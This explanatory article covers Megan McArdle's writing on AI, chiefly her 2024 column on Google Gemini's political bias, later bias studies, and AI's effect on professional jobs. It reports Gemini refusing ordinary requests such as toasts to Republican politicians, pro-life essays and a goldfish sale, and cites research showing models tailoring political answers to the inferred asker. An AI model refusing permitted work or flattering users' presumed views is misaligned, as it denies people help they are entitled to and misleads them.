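# Megan McArdle on artificial intelligence: political bias, jobs and risk

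## McArdle's career and political outlook

Megan McArdle is an American columnist who writes about economics, finance and government policy for The Washington Post. She has described herself as a "right-leaning libertarian", meaning roughly that she prefers markets and private choice to government direction and is closer to the American right than to the left. Since ChatGPT popularized chatbots in late 2022, she has repeatedly written and spoken about whether they favor one political side, how AI will affect professional jobs, and whether governments should slow its development. McArdle is a generalist with no background in AI research, but she had already spent two decades arguing in public about markets, regulation and social change. Some of those earlier arguments help explain her views on AI.

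### From Jane Galt to The Washington Post

McArdle studied English at the University of Pennsylvania and earned an MBA at the University of Chicago. In her third year at Pennsylvania, she canvassed for the Public Interest Research Groups, a nonprofit founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. She later wrote that the experience sped her shift from "ultraliberal" to libertarian.

McArdle's writing career began in November 2001, when she started a blog called Live from the WTC while working for a construction firm involved in the cleanup of the World Trade Center site. She signed it Jane Galt, after John Galt, the hero of Ayn Rand's pro-capitalist novel *Atlas Shrugged*. A year later she renamed it Asymmetrical Information, after the economists' term for a deal in which one side knows more than the other. The Economist hired her in 2003 to write for its website, and she founded its Free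 Exchange blog in October 2006. In August 2007 she left for The Atlantic, where she blogged full time and was business and economics editor by 2010. She moved to Newsweek and The Daily Beast in June 2012, and in June 2013 announced a move to Bloomberg View, the opinion arm of the financial news company. She joined The Washington Post as an opinion columnist in March 2018.

In her 2014 book, *The Up Side of Down: Why Failing Well Is the Key to Success*, McArdle argues that people, companies and whole economies improve by trying things, failing in ways they can recover from, and starting again. One of her examples is American bankruptcy law, which gives debtors an unusually easy fresh start. Her argument depends on failures being survivable, as they are for most new products. Much of the disagreement over regulating very advanced AI is about whether its failures would be survivable too.

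In 2025 McArdle became a contributing writer at The Dispatch, a conservative online magazine, while keeping her column at the Post. She also co-hosts the podcast Central Air with the journalists Josh Barro and Ben Dreyfuss, and hosts the Post's podcast Reasonably Optimistic. She seems to have still held all these roles in late 2026. The writer Michael Harriot (2026), in *Throwback Thursday*, attacked a column she published in the Post on September 27, and The Washington Post (2026) was still releasing episodes of Reasonably Optimistic in mid-November. The podcaster Razib Khan, in *Megan McArdle*, introduces her as a member of the Post's "op-ed board".

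### A practical libertarian

In 2012, the New York Times columnist David Brooks placed McArdle among a group of bloggers who start from broadly libertarian premises but don't apply them in a doctrinaire way. The philosopher John Holbo (2009), in *There Are Some Things That (Government) Money Can’t Buy*, quoted her telling critics of her views on health care to put aside their own ideological commitments and consider that she might be right. She often argues from consequences instead of rights. If she opposes a government program because she expects it to work badly, evidence about how it turns out can count against her, whereas such evidence would matter much less to an objection based on rights.

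McArdle's case against national health insurance is the clearest example. She made it in a series of posts in the summer of 2009, while Congress was debating the bills that became the Affordable Care Act. She argued that a government that pays for everyone's care will decide what counts as an acceptable standard of treatment, refuse to fund anything above it, and sooner or later control prices too. She predicted that a budget problem and a few populists in office would be enough to bring about price controls, in a passage that the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, reproduced. She expected drug companies to then lose their profits, and with them their reason to spend money on research. The companies would survive, but by doing something other than inventing drugs.

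Critics answered that other rich countries spent less and their people lived longer. McArdle replied that those countries did what she feared by capping what they paid for drugs and equipment. Isegoria's *Innovation is horribly wasteful and inefficient* (2009) quoted her as saying that a government-run system in the United States would destroy "the last really profitable market" for drugs and medical technology. First Things' *McArdle on Health Care* highlighted her second objection, that public insurance gives elites a license to manage how everyone else lives, since one person's obesity becomes a cost to everyone.

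The part of McArdle's argument that applies most directly to new technology is about unseen losses. In a passage quoted by the medical blogger Dr. Wes (2009) in *Medicare's Mythical Cost Savings*, she wrote that regulation can limit things people can measure, such as excess profits, but can do little about things they can't, such as the patients a drug might have cured if it had ever been invented.

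Ezra Klein, then at The Washington Post, complained that in 1,600 words McArdle had not linked to a single study or offered one number that she had not made up, and he attributed her case to "a visceral hatred of the government". Holbo (2009), in *McArdle vs. National Health Care*, made a more careful objection. He wrote that her argument rested entirely on slippery slopes, unintended consequences and suspicion of what reformers really wanted. He thought this reasonable up to a point, but objected that it showed only that things might go wrong, without showing how likely that was or how the harm compared with the reform's benefits.

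Holbo's objection seems harder to answer than Klein's. McArdle could have fixed a lack of citations by adding some, but counting only one side of the tradeoff is a flaw in the form of her argument. She was right that a count of existing treatments will always miss the ones that a policy prevented, and this is a real gap in how people judge regulation. But this also makes her claim hard to refute, because nobody can count uninvented drugs to show that there are few of them. The law that Congress passed in 2010 kept private insurers, so her prediction about a national system was never directly tested.

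Critics again challenged her use of evidence that winter, when she argued in The Atlantic that having health insurance does not necessarily lower a person's risk of dying. Steadman (2010) reported in Kaiser Health News that J. Michael McWilliams, a health policy researcher at Harvard, had reviewed the literature and concluded that McArdle cherry-picked her papers. Klein called the article "interesting but ultimately misleading". The New Republic's *Medical Spending* argued that her claim about insurance was in tension with her wish to protect medical spending, because the case for controlling costs gets stronger if coverage does so little for the people who have it. The magazine's explanation was that a strong dislike of government intervention led her to data that suited it. That motive is hard to prove, but the two positions are in tension regardless.

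### Humility about social change

On April 2, 2005, four years before the health care posts, McArdle had also used the idea of unforeseen effects in a very long essay on same-sex marriage, in which she declined to take a side. She criticized an argument she kept hearing from supporters, who said they would still get married if gay people could, so it was ridiculous to think that same-sex marriage might weaken the institution.

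McArdle answered, as an economist would, that the marginal case matters most, meaning the person who is already close to deciding the other way, and that the educated people making the argument were probably not that person. A rise in income tax does not make most workers cut their hours, but it may lead a consultant who was hesitating over one more project to turn it down. She told her readers that "the limits of your imagination are not the limits of reality" and described three reforms whose supporters had laughed at the critics. By her account, senators rejected a cap on income tax rates, which she believed was 10 percent, because Americans would never stand for rates that high. Welfare reformers could not imagine that benefits for unmarried mothers would lead to more of them, and advocates of easier divorce expected only a small increase in divorces. In the last two cases, McArdle wrote,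 the change was bigger than even the opponents had predicted, because each person who acted differently made it easier for the next to do so.

She also borrowed a parable from the English writer G. K. Chesterton. A reformer finds a fence across a road and wants to remove it because he sees no use for it. Chesterton's advice is to refuse permission until the reformer can explain why somebody put it there. McArdle said that society needs to change things all the time, and that she was not proposing a general precautionary principle, which would prevent all reform. She wanted people to think harder before trusting their own imaginations. She had long asked this of liberals who wanted to change markets, and said she was now asking it of her own side.

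The replies were good, and Alas' *Interesting Discussion on Same-Sex Marriage* collected many of them. A commenter named Jesse pointed out that supporters were asking why the change would affect any heterosexual's incentives, not reasoning from their own behavior to everyone's. The proper answer to that question is to name an incentive, and McArdle's tax, welfare and divorce examples all had an obvious one. Jim Henley, of the blog Unqualified Offerings, asked for a closer parallel, a case in which opening an institution to one group had made another group abandon it. The blogger Kip Esquire observed that the reforms she cited had applied to everyone alike, while marriage law excluded a particular group, whose claim to equal treatment did not depend on anybody's behavior at the margin.

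Jesse's point is the strongest. Without some account of how the harm would come about, an appeal to unforeseen effects counts equally against every change, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. McArdle had partly conceded this by saying that she could tell a plausible story either way. Not all her readers stayed neutral, though. In 2008, during the campaign over Proposition 8, California's ballot measure against same-sex marriage, an admirer pasted her essay into the comments under a blog's copy of Peter Steinfels's *A Liberal Explains His Rejection of Same-Sex Marriage* (2007). The other comments supported the measure. McArdle had already written that her request for humility probably favored opponents of same-sex marriage, and that she couldn't help that.

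McArdle's 2005 marriage essay and 2009 health care posts both start from the idea that people judge a change by the effects they can picture, and that the other effects may be larger. AI is both an innovation and a very large social change, so the two arguments raise different worries about it, and neither text settles which should take priority. Someone who took the health care posts as a guide would worry about the cures and inventions that regulation might prevent. The marriage essay would instead give them reason to worry about what happens to jobs, schools and habits of mind when a technology alters them quickly, and to distrust anyone who said that it was bound to be fine.

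### Being wrong about Iraq

McArdle loudly supported the Iraq War before and after the American invasion of 2003. By January 2007 her critics were treating her support as an established error. Daniel (2007), in *Back up on that horse!*, mocked her for what came next. As he told it, she informed the people who had been right that they shouldn't be smug and that everyone should learn from the experience. His version is a caricature, but it shows how awkward it is to draw lessons about judgment from one's own mistake while people who judged better are still part of the debate.

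On August 27, 2010, she published "I Wuz Wrong" in The Atlantic, a post partially admitting error over the war. It seems to have been part of a small trend, since a day later Seliger (2010), in *being wrong and a partial list of ways ive been wrong*, remarked that several economics bloggers had been writing about their mistakes. He mentioned McArdle in connection with the "Great Moderation", the long period of stability in the American economy that many people thought was permanent until the financial crisis.

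The admission was partial and came seven years after the invasion. Many commentators never write one, and hers is consistent with the book she published in 2014. It is modestly useful to readers of her AI columns as a reminder that she has been confidently wrong about a very large issue, and as some evidence that she will eventually admit such mistakes.

### The owner of the Post

Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon, bought The Washington Post in 2013. Amazon sells AI services through its cloud business and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In February 2025 Bezos announced that the Post's opinion section would support personal liberties and free markets and leave opposing views to other publications.

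McArdle was making free-market arguments in 2009, and she had been at the Post for almost seven years when Bezos changed its opinion policy to support free markets. Her column on Google's Gemini chatbot came out a year before the change. The policy is therefore a poor explanation for her views, though some readers have seen Bezos's influence in her work. *BEZOS ENERGY* (Vazquez, 2026), a post on the conservative site NewsBusters, took her criticism of socialism in June 2026 as a sign that his "free market reforms" had influenced the paper's older commentators. The policy is more likely to affect what appears alongside her columns, since a section committed to free markets is less likely to print a strong case for regulating AI, and Bezos has money at stake in the outcome.

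### The writing on AI

The chatbots that McArdle writes about run on large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict and produce language from large amounts of text. Developers then train a model further on sample answers and people's ratings of the model's replies, making some kinds of answer more likely and others less. A chatbot's answers about politics therefore depend on both the text the model learned from and its developers' choices, whether or not they meant those choices to be political.

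Besides the texts and episodes below, McArdle has given a TED talk on AI and discussed the subject in interviews with Khan and in The Free Press' *The Queen of Unpopular Opinions*.

- **February 2024:** a Washington Post column on Google's Gemini.
- **2024 to 2026:** columns on AI and professional jobs, journalism among them, and in 2026 a public dispute over writers' use of chatbots.
- **October 30, 2026:** an episode of Reasonably Optimistic with Kevin Roose, author of *The AGI Chronicles*, on the history of the AI race.
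- **November 6, 2026:** an episode with the legal journalist David Lat on the collapse of the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, which also covered AI and the training of young lawyers.

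## The February 2024 column on Google Gemini

In early February 2024, Google gave its chatbot Gemini a tool for creating images of people. Users soon discovered that Gemini would generally refuse to draw an all-white group, even when that was historically accurate, but would draw groups of only people of color. It also produced racially diverse Nazis and female popes. Google suspended the creation of images of people on Thursday, February 22. McArdle changed her mind while writing her column, which appeared in the Post the following Tuesday.

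### From pictures to politics

In the column's opening, which OODA Loop reproduced, McArdle recalled that Gemini's problems seemed "mostly amusing" and the blunder "understandable" when she sat down to write on Friday morning. Her example was a picture of a doctor. An image generator copies patterns from the pictures it learned from, so if most of them show doctors of one race or sex, it may draw nearly all doctors that way. Developers therefore have a sensible reason to add variety, but McArdle thought Google had overcorrected.

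Gemini's text answers changed that judgment, because an overzealous attempt to diversify pictures could explain a female pope but not these answers. Google had switched off the pictures but not the rest of the chatbot, and McArdle began testing it. RedState's *Even WaPo Admits Google's AI Bots Are an Absolute Disaster* quoted many of her results. Gemini wrote toasts to Democratic politicians, including Ilhan Omar, a controversial congresswoman from Minnesota, but rejected every elected Republican she tried as too controversial, even Brian Kemp, the governor of Georgia, who had stood up to Donald Trump over the 2020 election. It condemned the Holocaust readily but added caveats about complexity when she asked about Stalin and Mao. It would praise essays in favor of abortion rights but not essays against them. It also wrote a sonnet for McArdle but not for George Will, a conservative fellow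 columnist at the Post.

McArdle thought Google had avoided offending the leftmost 5 percent of Americans by offending the rightmost 50 percent. She was "at a loss to explain" why a company would offend half its customers and half the politicians who regulate it, and she questioned the basic competence of Google's management.

McArdle also concluded that Gemini had exposed unwritten rules that people in technology, media and education already followed. Under these rules, it is "generally safe to punch right, but rarely to punch left", left-leaning sources count as neutral while right-leaning ones count as biased, and diversity means race and sex but not viewpoint or religion. Gemini had applied the rules so crudely that everyone could see them. McArdle found this hopeful because it showed that the rules were unworkable in a country that is about half Republican, and she called it the first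 step toward "something considerably looser".

### What a few prompts can show

Giving a chatbot matching requests from opposite political sides is a sound way to look for bias, and McArdle's choice of politicians made her result stronger evidence. If Gemini had been avoiding controversy in general, it should have had more trouble with Omar than with Kemp.

Her prompts can't show how common the problem was, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time and she reported no repeated trials. By her own account, everyone on social media seemed to be provoking Gemini and posting the results, and people post the strangest ones. Still, others found similar results. Ross Douthat, in a column carried by The San Juan Daily Star, described how the journalist Tim Carney got Gemini to make a case for being child-free but not for having a large family. Ben Thompson, who writes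 the technology newsletter Stratechery, collected more examples, including a refusal to write a brief about fossil fuels. The unequal treatment was probably real, but McArdle's 5 and 50 percent are figures of speech, since nobody had measured whom Gemini offended.

### Google's explanation and the possible causes

Google quickly gave two reasons for the pictures in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). It had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. This fits McArdle's first, charitable reading of the images, but it doesn't explain toasts or essays about abortion.

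Sergey Brin, Google's cofounder, came closer to addressing the text. *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that he blamed the image failure mostly on a lack of thorough testing, an explanation that supports McArdle's doubts about management. He also said that Google did not know why its model leaned left in many cases and had not intended it to. He added that any text model, including ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok, would produce things that feel far left if people tested it deeply enough.

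Later research largely supports Brin. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had about 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. Harrison (2025) reported in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models on 18 of the questions. Models from Musk's company xAI were rated the second most slanted, after OpenAI's. These ratings are perceptions, and Hall acknowledged that people may see an accurate answer as slanted. But if a company run by a loud critic of "woke" AI had the same problem, Google's office politics can't be the whole explanation.

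One possible cause is the text that models learn from. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the training data of three open models and used other language models to sort the documents by political leaning. Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. The positions in the data also correlated strongly with the models' positions on eight policy issues (r = 0.88). Eight issues is a small number, and a correlation doesn't prove that the data caused the lean, but this is the most direct evidence available.

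A model's political lean may also come from the later stage of training, which uses sample answers and human ratings. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) compared models before and after this stage and found that the finished versions cast more votes for Joe Biden in a simulated election. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) found a clear lean only in finished models, but cautioned that unfinished ones often answer political questions incoherently, which could hide a lean picked up from the original text.

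The ratings need not be political to have this effect. Developers often train a "reward model", a second system that scores replies so that the chatbot can learn to produce better ones. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) describes reward models trained only to prefer true statements to false ones. The training statements covered everyday facts and scientific information, and the researchers removed the explicitly political material they found. In 11 of 12 cases, the models still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.

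Developers can also add standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation, and these can change its political answers a good deal. Westwood's group, the Polarization Research Lab, found in *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) that a simple instruction to be neutral significantly reduced the slant people perceived, especially among Republicans.

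Neither Raghavan nor Brin said how much each of these contributed to Gemini's text answers. Most likely, models pick up a mild lean from their data and ratings, and Google's extra tuning and caution made Gemini's much worse. If so, Google did not deliberately program a political code, but it may still have been negligent, because it could have found the lean by trying the kind of paired requests that McArdle tried over a weekend.

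### The charge against media and universities

The best reply to McArdle's second conclusion is that Gemini was biased, but its output is poor evidence of how people at newspapers and universities behave. Thompson's examples included refusals to promote meat and to help sell a goldfish, and a newsroom or faculty is unlikely to have an unwritten rule about goldfish. Gemini also declined to write George Will a sonnet, though the Post had been publishing him for decades. On this view, Gemini was a badly tested product whose rules were cruder than those of any institution.

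Defenders of the media and universities can add that unequal treatment is sometimes correct. An editor who is harder on false claims about an election than on true ones isn't biased, even if one party makes more of the false claims. This is a good argument against treating balance as the same thing as fairness, and the results from the truth-trained reward models are at least compatible with it. But it doesn't justify Gemini's worst answers. Kemp had been on the right side of the dispute over the 2020 election, and the facts about Stalin and Mao don't need more caveats than those about the Holocaust.

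The training-data research partly supports McArdle, since journalists and academics write some of what models learn from. But the support is limited, because Ceron and colleagues counted documents without tracing the lean to particular institutions, and about 95 percent of the documents in the main training sets had no detectable lean. McArdle may well be right about the unwritten rules, since she was describing what she had seen in two decades of working in the media. But Gemini was more an illustration of those rules than a test of whether they exist, and evidence for them would have to come from newsrooms and universities.

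### The order on "woke AI"

McArdle expected the embarrassment to lead to looser rules, but the federal government responded with new written ones. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order did not name Google, but its first example of the problem was a "major AI model" that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers.

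The order requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system. The order covers only government purchasing, and it says the federal government should be hesitant to regulate how private AI models work.

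Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) pointed out a problem with the order's definition of bias, which depends partly on the government's own position on contested subjects such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects to. It calls one side's ideas dogma, and it is stricter in at least one respect than the code McArdle wanted to replace, because it is enforced. Her column predates the order by almost 17 months, so it can't be read as an endorsement.

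Enforcement looks fairly light so far. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025, and the Department of Energy (2026) told its buyers in May to put the two principles into all new orders for language models. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and scrutinizes existing contracts only weakly. The think tank Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that all but Grok had changed little in response to the shift in Washington.

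### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025, while, as Fortune (2025) noted of Anthropic's, the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions running from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model then graded the answers for five faults:

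- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- offering political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side only
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones, and its models were least objective when answering charged liberal questions. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Those responses include nonpolitical ones, such as recipes and computer code, so the rate among political answers could be far higher.

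Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is much closer to what McArdle did, but on a far larger scale. The company gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for help on the same topic from opposite sides, and checked whether the two answers were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, compared with 96 for Grok 4, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, which is a conflict of interest, though GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. The Claude models also had standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no standing instructions.

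In October 2026 Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99 percent for its Claude 5.5 models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a site run by machines, found no published information on how many prompt pairs Anthropic used or who or what graded them. In its small test, a judge from outside Anthropic rated two of the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs.

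### Measurements from 2026

Outside tests have been less flattering, and their results conflict. McArdle's newspaper, the Washington Post, ran one in June 2026, modeled on a study by Westwood and colleagues. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) found that the model behind ChatGPT gave an exclusively right-leaning answer just once. It gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, according to AInauten's summary of the article. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left's case 43 percent of the time and both sides otherwise. Even Arya, a model that the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles", made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. AInauten also noted that the Post limited answers to 30 words. That limit makes it harder to cover two sides, so ordinary conversations may be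 more balanced.

Grok has moved further than the other models. On a scale from -100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal), *PoliticsBench* (2026) placed seven of eight models between 19 and 39 in extended role-play. Grok's average was slightly right of center but not reliably different from zero. By October the gap looked much wider. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reported that the research studio Convovo had asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The instruction not to hedge also ruled out a noncommittal answer, which is what a neutral chatbot ought to give.

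The differences shrink when models write freely. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Most of the models were near the middle of Swedish politics, and only Grok stood out. The Swedish middle is different from the American one, so this doesn't contradict the American results.

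A model's political answers also depend on who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires and changed only what the asker said about themselves. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 most partisan questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less, apparently because the models already answered as if the asker were a researcher who wanted a liberal answer. A single score is therefore a poor guide to what a conservative user will see, and the same doubt applies to McArdle's prompts.

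Gemini has changed in the direction McArdle hoped for. Americans in the 2025 study by Westwood and colleagues rated Google's models the least slanted of any company's, on average indistinguishable from neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in Anthropic's test, at 97 percent, without any standing instructions. In the Post's test, Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers. Nobody ran these tests on the version McArdle used, so it is unclear how much Gemini has improved, or how much of the improvement is due to the embarrassment of 2024. The underlying lean hasn't gone away. On the Political Compass, one of Törnberg and Schimmel's questionnaires, Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for the furthest left of the six models when they were given no information about who was asking. But McArdle's complaint was that Gemini would do things for one side that it refused to do for the other,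 and Google seems to have largely fixed that.

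## AI and professional jobs, including journalism

In a Post column of April 29, 2024, two months after the Gemini column, McArdle predicted that AI would take many jobs from the professional class, meaning college-educated workers who mainly handle words, data or ideas. She also predicted that these workers would fight back politically. A year later she advised readers on how to prepare. In 2026 her own use of chatbots started a public quarrel about which parts of a writer's job a machine may do.

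### Taking their own medicine

McArdle's column, reprinted in The Bend Bulletin (2024), began with the advice that people like her had given to factory workers. She recalled being born in 1973, just as American manufacturing went into decline. She later voted for Bill Clinton because she agreed with him that trade and automation would make Americans better off overall, though some factory workers would lose their jobs. She also agreed that the government could ease the change by sending more young people to college and retraining older workers for service jobs. College seemed worthwhile because of the college wage premium, the percentage by which graduates' average pay exceeds that of workers without a degree. By McArdle's figures, the premium was 40 percent when she was born, 60 percent when she finished college and close to 80 percent in 2024.

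McArdle still thought the advice broadly correct, but she doubted that professionals would follow it themselves. In her lifetime, automation had mostly replaced working-class labor. She cited the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wrote in 2002 that the idea that technology favors skilled workers belongs to the 20th century. In the 19th century, steam-driven machines replaced many skilled artisans, and AI seemed to her likely to replace skilled workers too.

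McArdle didn't expect the country to get poorer. She thought AI would create good jobs as well as destroy them, and that even people who missed out on those jobs would share in the prosperity. But she had said the same to workers displaced by Chinese imports, and she now accepted part of their reply. Average household incomes had risen in every income quintile in America between 1979 and 2020, yet people "care about their role as producers" and about their place in society, and both had been declining for the working class. *AI is coming for the professional class. Expect outrage -- and fear* (Celerity, 2024), a post on the forum Democratic Underground, copied a passage missing from the reprint, in which McArdle wrote that jobs in retail or on the lower rungs of health care have less status than the old factory jobs, even when they pay as well.

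If AI took over well-paid knowledge work and left people with tasks like chopping vegetables, the working class would gain on professionals, and incomes might be closer together, as they were in the 1950s. Politicians had long claimed to want this. McArdle expected the educated people who were losing ground to revolt anyway, as the working class had when it embraced protectionism and Donald Trump. She couldn't picture upper-middle-class parents telling their own children to look for steady work in a warehouse.

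McArdle's economic prediction could come true without her political one if professionals lost their jobs and put up with it. Professionals could also revolt without losing their jobs, since people often revolt over losses they only fear.

### Autor's hopeful alternative

In February 2024 David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, had published a much more cheerful account, *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*. He started from the idea that a job pays well when it requires scarce expertise. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but controllers earned a median of $132,250 in 2022 and guards $33,380, because it takes years to train a controller.

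Earlier computers could only follow explicit rules. They took over routine clerical and production work, which shrank the middle of the labor market, and made doctors and lawyers more valuable by giving them information faster. Nobody could program a doctor's judgment, because much of it consists of things doctors know but can't spell out. AI learns from examples instead of rules, so it can acquire some of that judgment and make it available to others. Autor hoped that people with solid training but no elite degree could then do some of the work now reserved for doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors. Training still matters in this account, just as a nail gun saves a roofer time but may badly injure an untrained hobbyist. Autor called his thesis "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable".

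Autor and McArdle disagree less than it seems, since both thought AI could narrow the gap between professionals and everyone else. McArdle imagined professionals falling into service work, while Autor imagined other workers moving up into professional work. Autor's version would plainly be better to live in, but it would cost professionals money, because he wanted AI to weaken what he called the monopoly power of doctors and lawyers. A doctor whose income fell because nurses could do more might be as angry as one replaced by a machine. McArdle could therefore be right about the politics even if Autor is right about the economics.

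Autor's case also depends on AI remaining mostly an adviser. He wrote that it was "not trustworthy with facts and numbers", so a sensible human still had plenty to do. The more often AI can finish a whole task alone, the less reason an employer has to pay a moderately trained person to work alongside it.

### What has happened to jobs

In 2024, McArdle had little evidence of job losses from AI. She cited a Bloomberg report of 4,600 AI-related layoffs in nine months and admitted that this was not enormous. In his 2026 column *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, Ezra Klein noted that about 5 million Americans leave or lose a job every month.

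Two studies from 2025 give better evidence, though they seem at first to conflict. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either through 2024, and their estimates ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent.

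In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to compare workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, even after accounting for company-wide shocks. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

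Both results can be right. The Danish survey reached people who already had jobs, so it would tend to miss graduates whom nobody hired. The American pattern also matches a prediction in *Automating the Professions*, The Glittering Eye's reply to McArdle's column, that AI would replace entry-level professional jobs first. The post called this "almost entirely backwards", because a profession that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually have no senior ones. Still, young software developers had other troubles after 2022, including higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom, and their effects are hard to separate completely from those of AI.

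The national figures are just as mixed. Klein pointed out that unemployment was 4.3 percent in March 2026, about the same as in March 2020, and that demand for software engineers was booming. But McNerney (2026), in *AI could cause a Jobs Armageddon. We can't let it happen*, wrote that the country had added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 1.46 million the year before. McNerney, a California state senator, acknowledged that many economists partly blamed tariffs, immigration policy and interest rates. Unemployment can stay low while hiring is weak if companies keep their staff but recruit few new people, which is hardest on the young.

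Klein also gave reasons why professional jobs might survive. After the first electronic spreadsheet appeared in 1979, people predicted mass unemployment for bookkeepers, but the number of accountants quadrupled over the next 40 years because cheaper analysis made companies want more of it. Klein also cited the economist Alex Imas, who expects that as people get richer, they will spend more on services in which human contact matters, such as personal training, tutoring and therapy. This is a good answer to fears of mass unemployment, but it only partly answers McArdle, because a lawyer who becomes a personal trainer may still feel demoted.

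The evidence so far supports a narrower prediction than McArdle's. AI has probably made some professions harder to enter, while most people already in them have kept their jobs. Neither study measured the college wage premium, so neither shows whether it has begun to fall.

### Signs of a revolt

According to Klein, a Quinnipiac poll in March 2026 found that 70 percent of Americans thought AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year earlier, but only 30 percent were worried about their own jobs. That gap fits McArdle's remark in 2024 that she kept hearing people say a machine could never do what they do. The figures cover Americans of all kinds, so they don't show that educated people in particular are turning against AI.

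AI might provoke a revolt even without very large job losses. Klein argued that it could be harder to cope with AI displacing 8 million workers than 80 million. When nearly everyone was in trouble during the pandemic, the government supported incomes generously. Competition with China eliminated perhaps 2 million jobs, few enough that the country did very little for the people who lost them. If Klein is right, McArdle's comparison with Chinese imports holds even under fairly modest forecasts of job loss.

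Professionals are unlikely to behave exactly like factory workers, though. The Glittering Eye noted that lawyers and doctors have the political clout to keep machines out of their jobs, much as licensing rules already keep out other competitors. People who can get a rule changed have less need for a populist movement. Some of the resistance so far has come through unions and politicians. In March 2026, Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) reported that the union at ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, had authorized the first American newsroom strike over AI protections. McNerney, who appealed for action to prevent AI job losses, is a sitting legislator. These efforts look like the protectionism that McArdle predicted, but on a small scale, and educated workers have not yet formed a counterpart to Trump's movement. She gave no date for her prediction, so it is too early to call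 it wrong.

Her choice between a profession and a warehouse also leaves out many decent jobs. In Slow Boring's *A.I. progress is giving me writer's block*, the columnist Matthew Yglesias expected demand for major kinds of white-collar work to fall sharply, and suggested this could send talented people back into teaching. Schools lost many such people when other professions opened to women. A move from law to teaching might mean less money without the humiliation McArdle had in mind.

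### The "AI prepper"

On May 6, 2025, McArdle published a more practical column, "If you haven't been worrying about AI, it's time to start preparing". Falls Church Independent's *Column by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quoted its main advice, that anyone whose job "involves words, data or ideas needs to become an AI prepper". Preppers stock up for disasters, and McArdle meant preparing for AI to disrupt society, especially work. She expected AI to compete with people at writing articles and making videos and podcasts. When she asked people what they were going to do about it, most stared blankly or shrugged.

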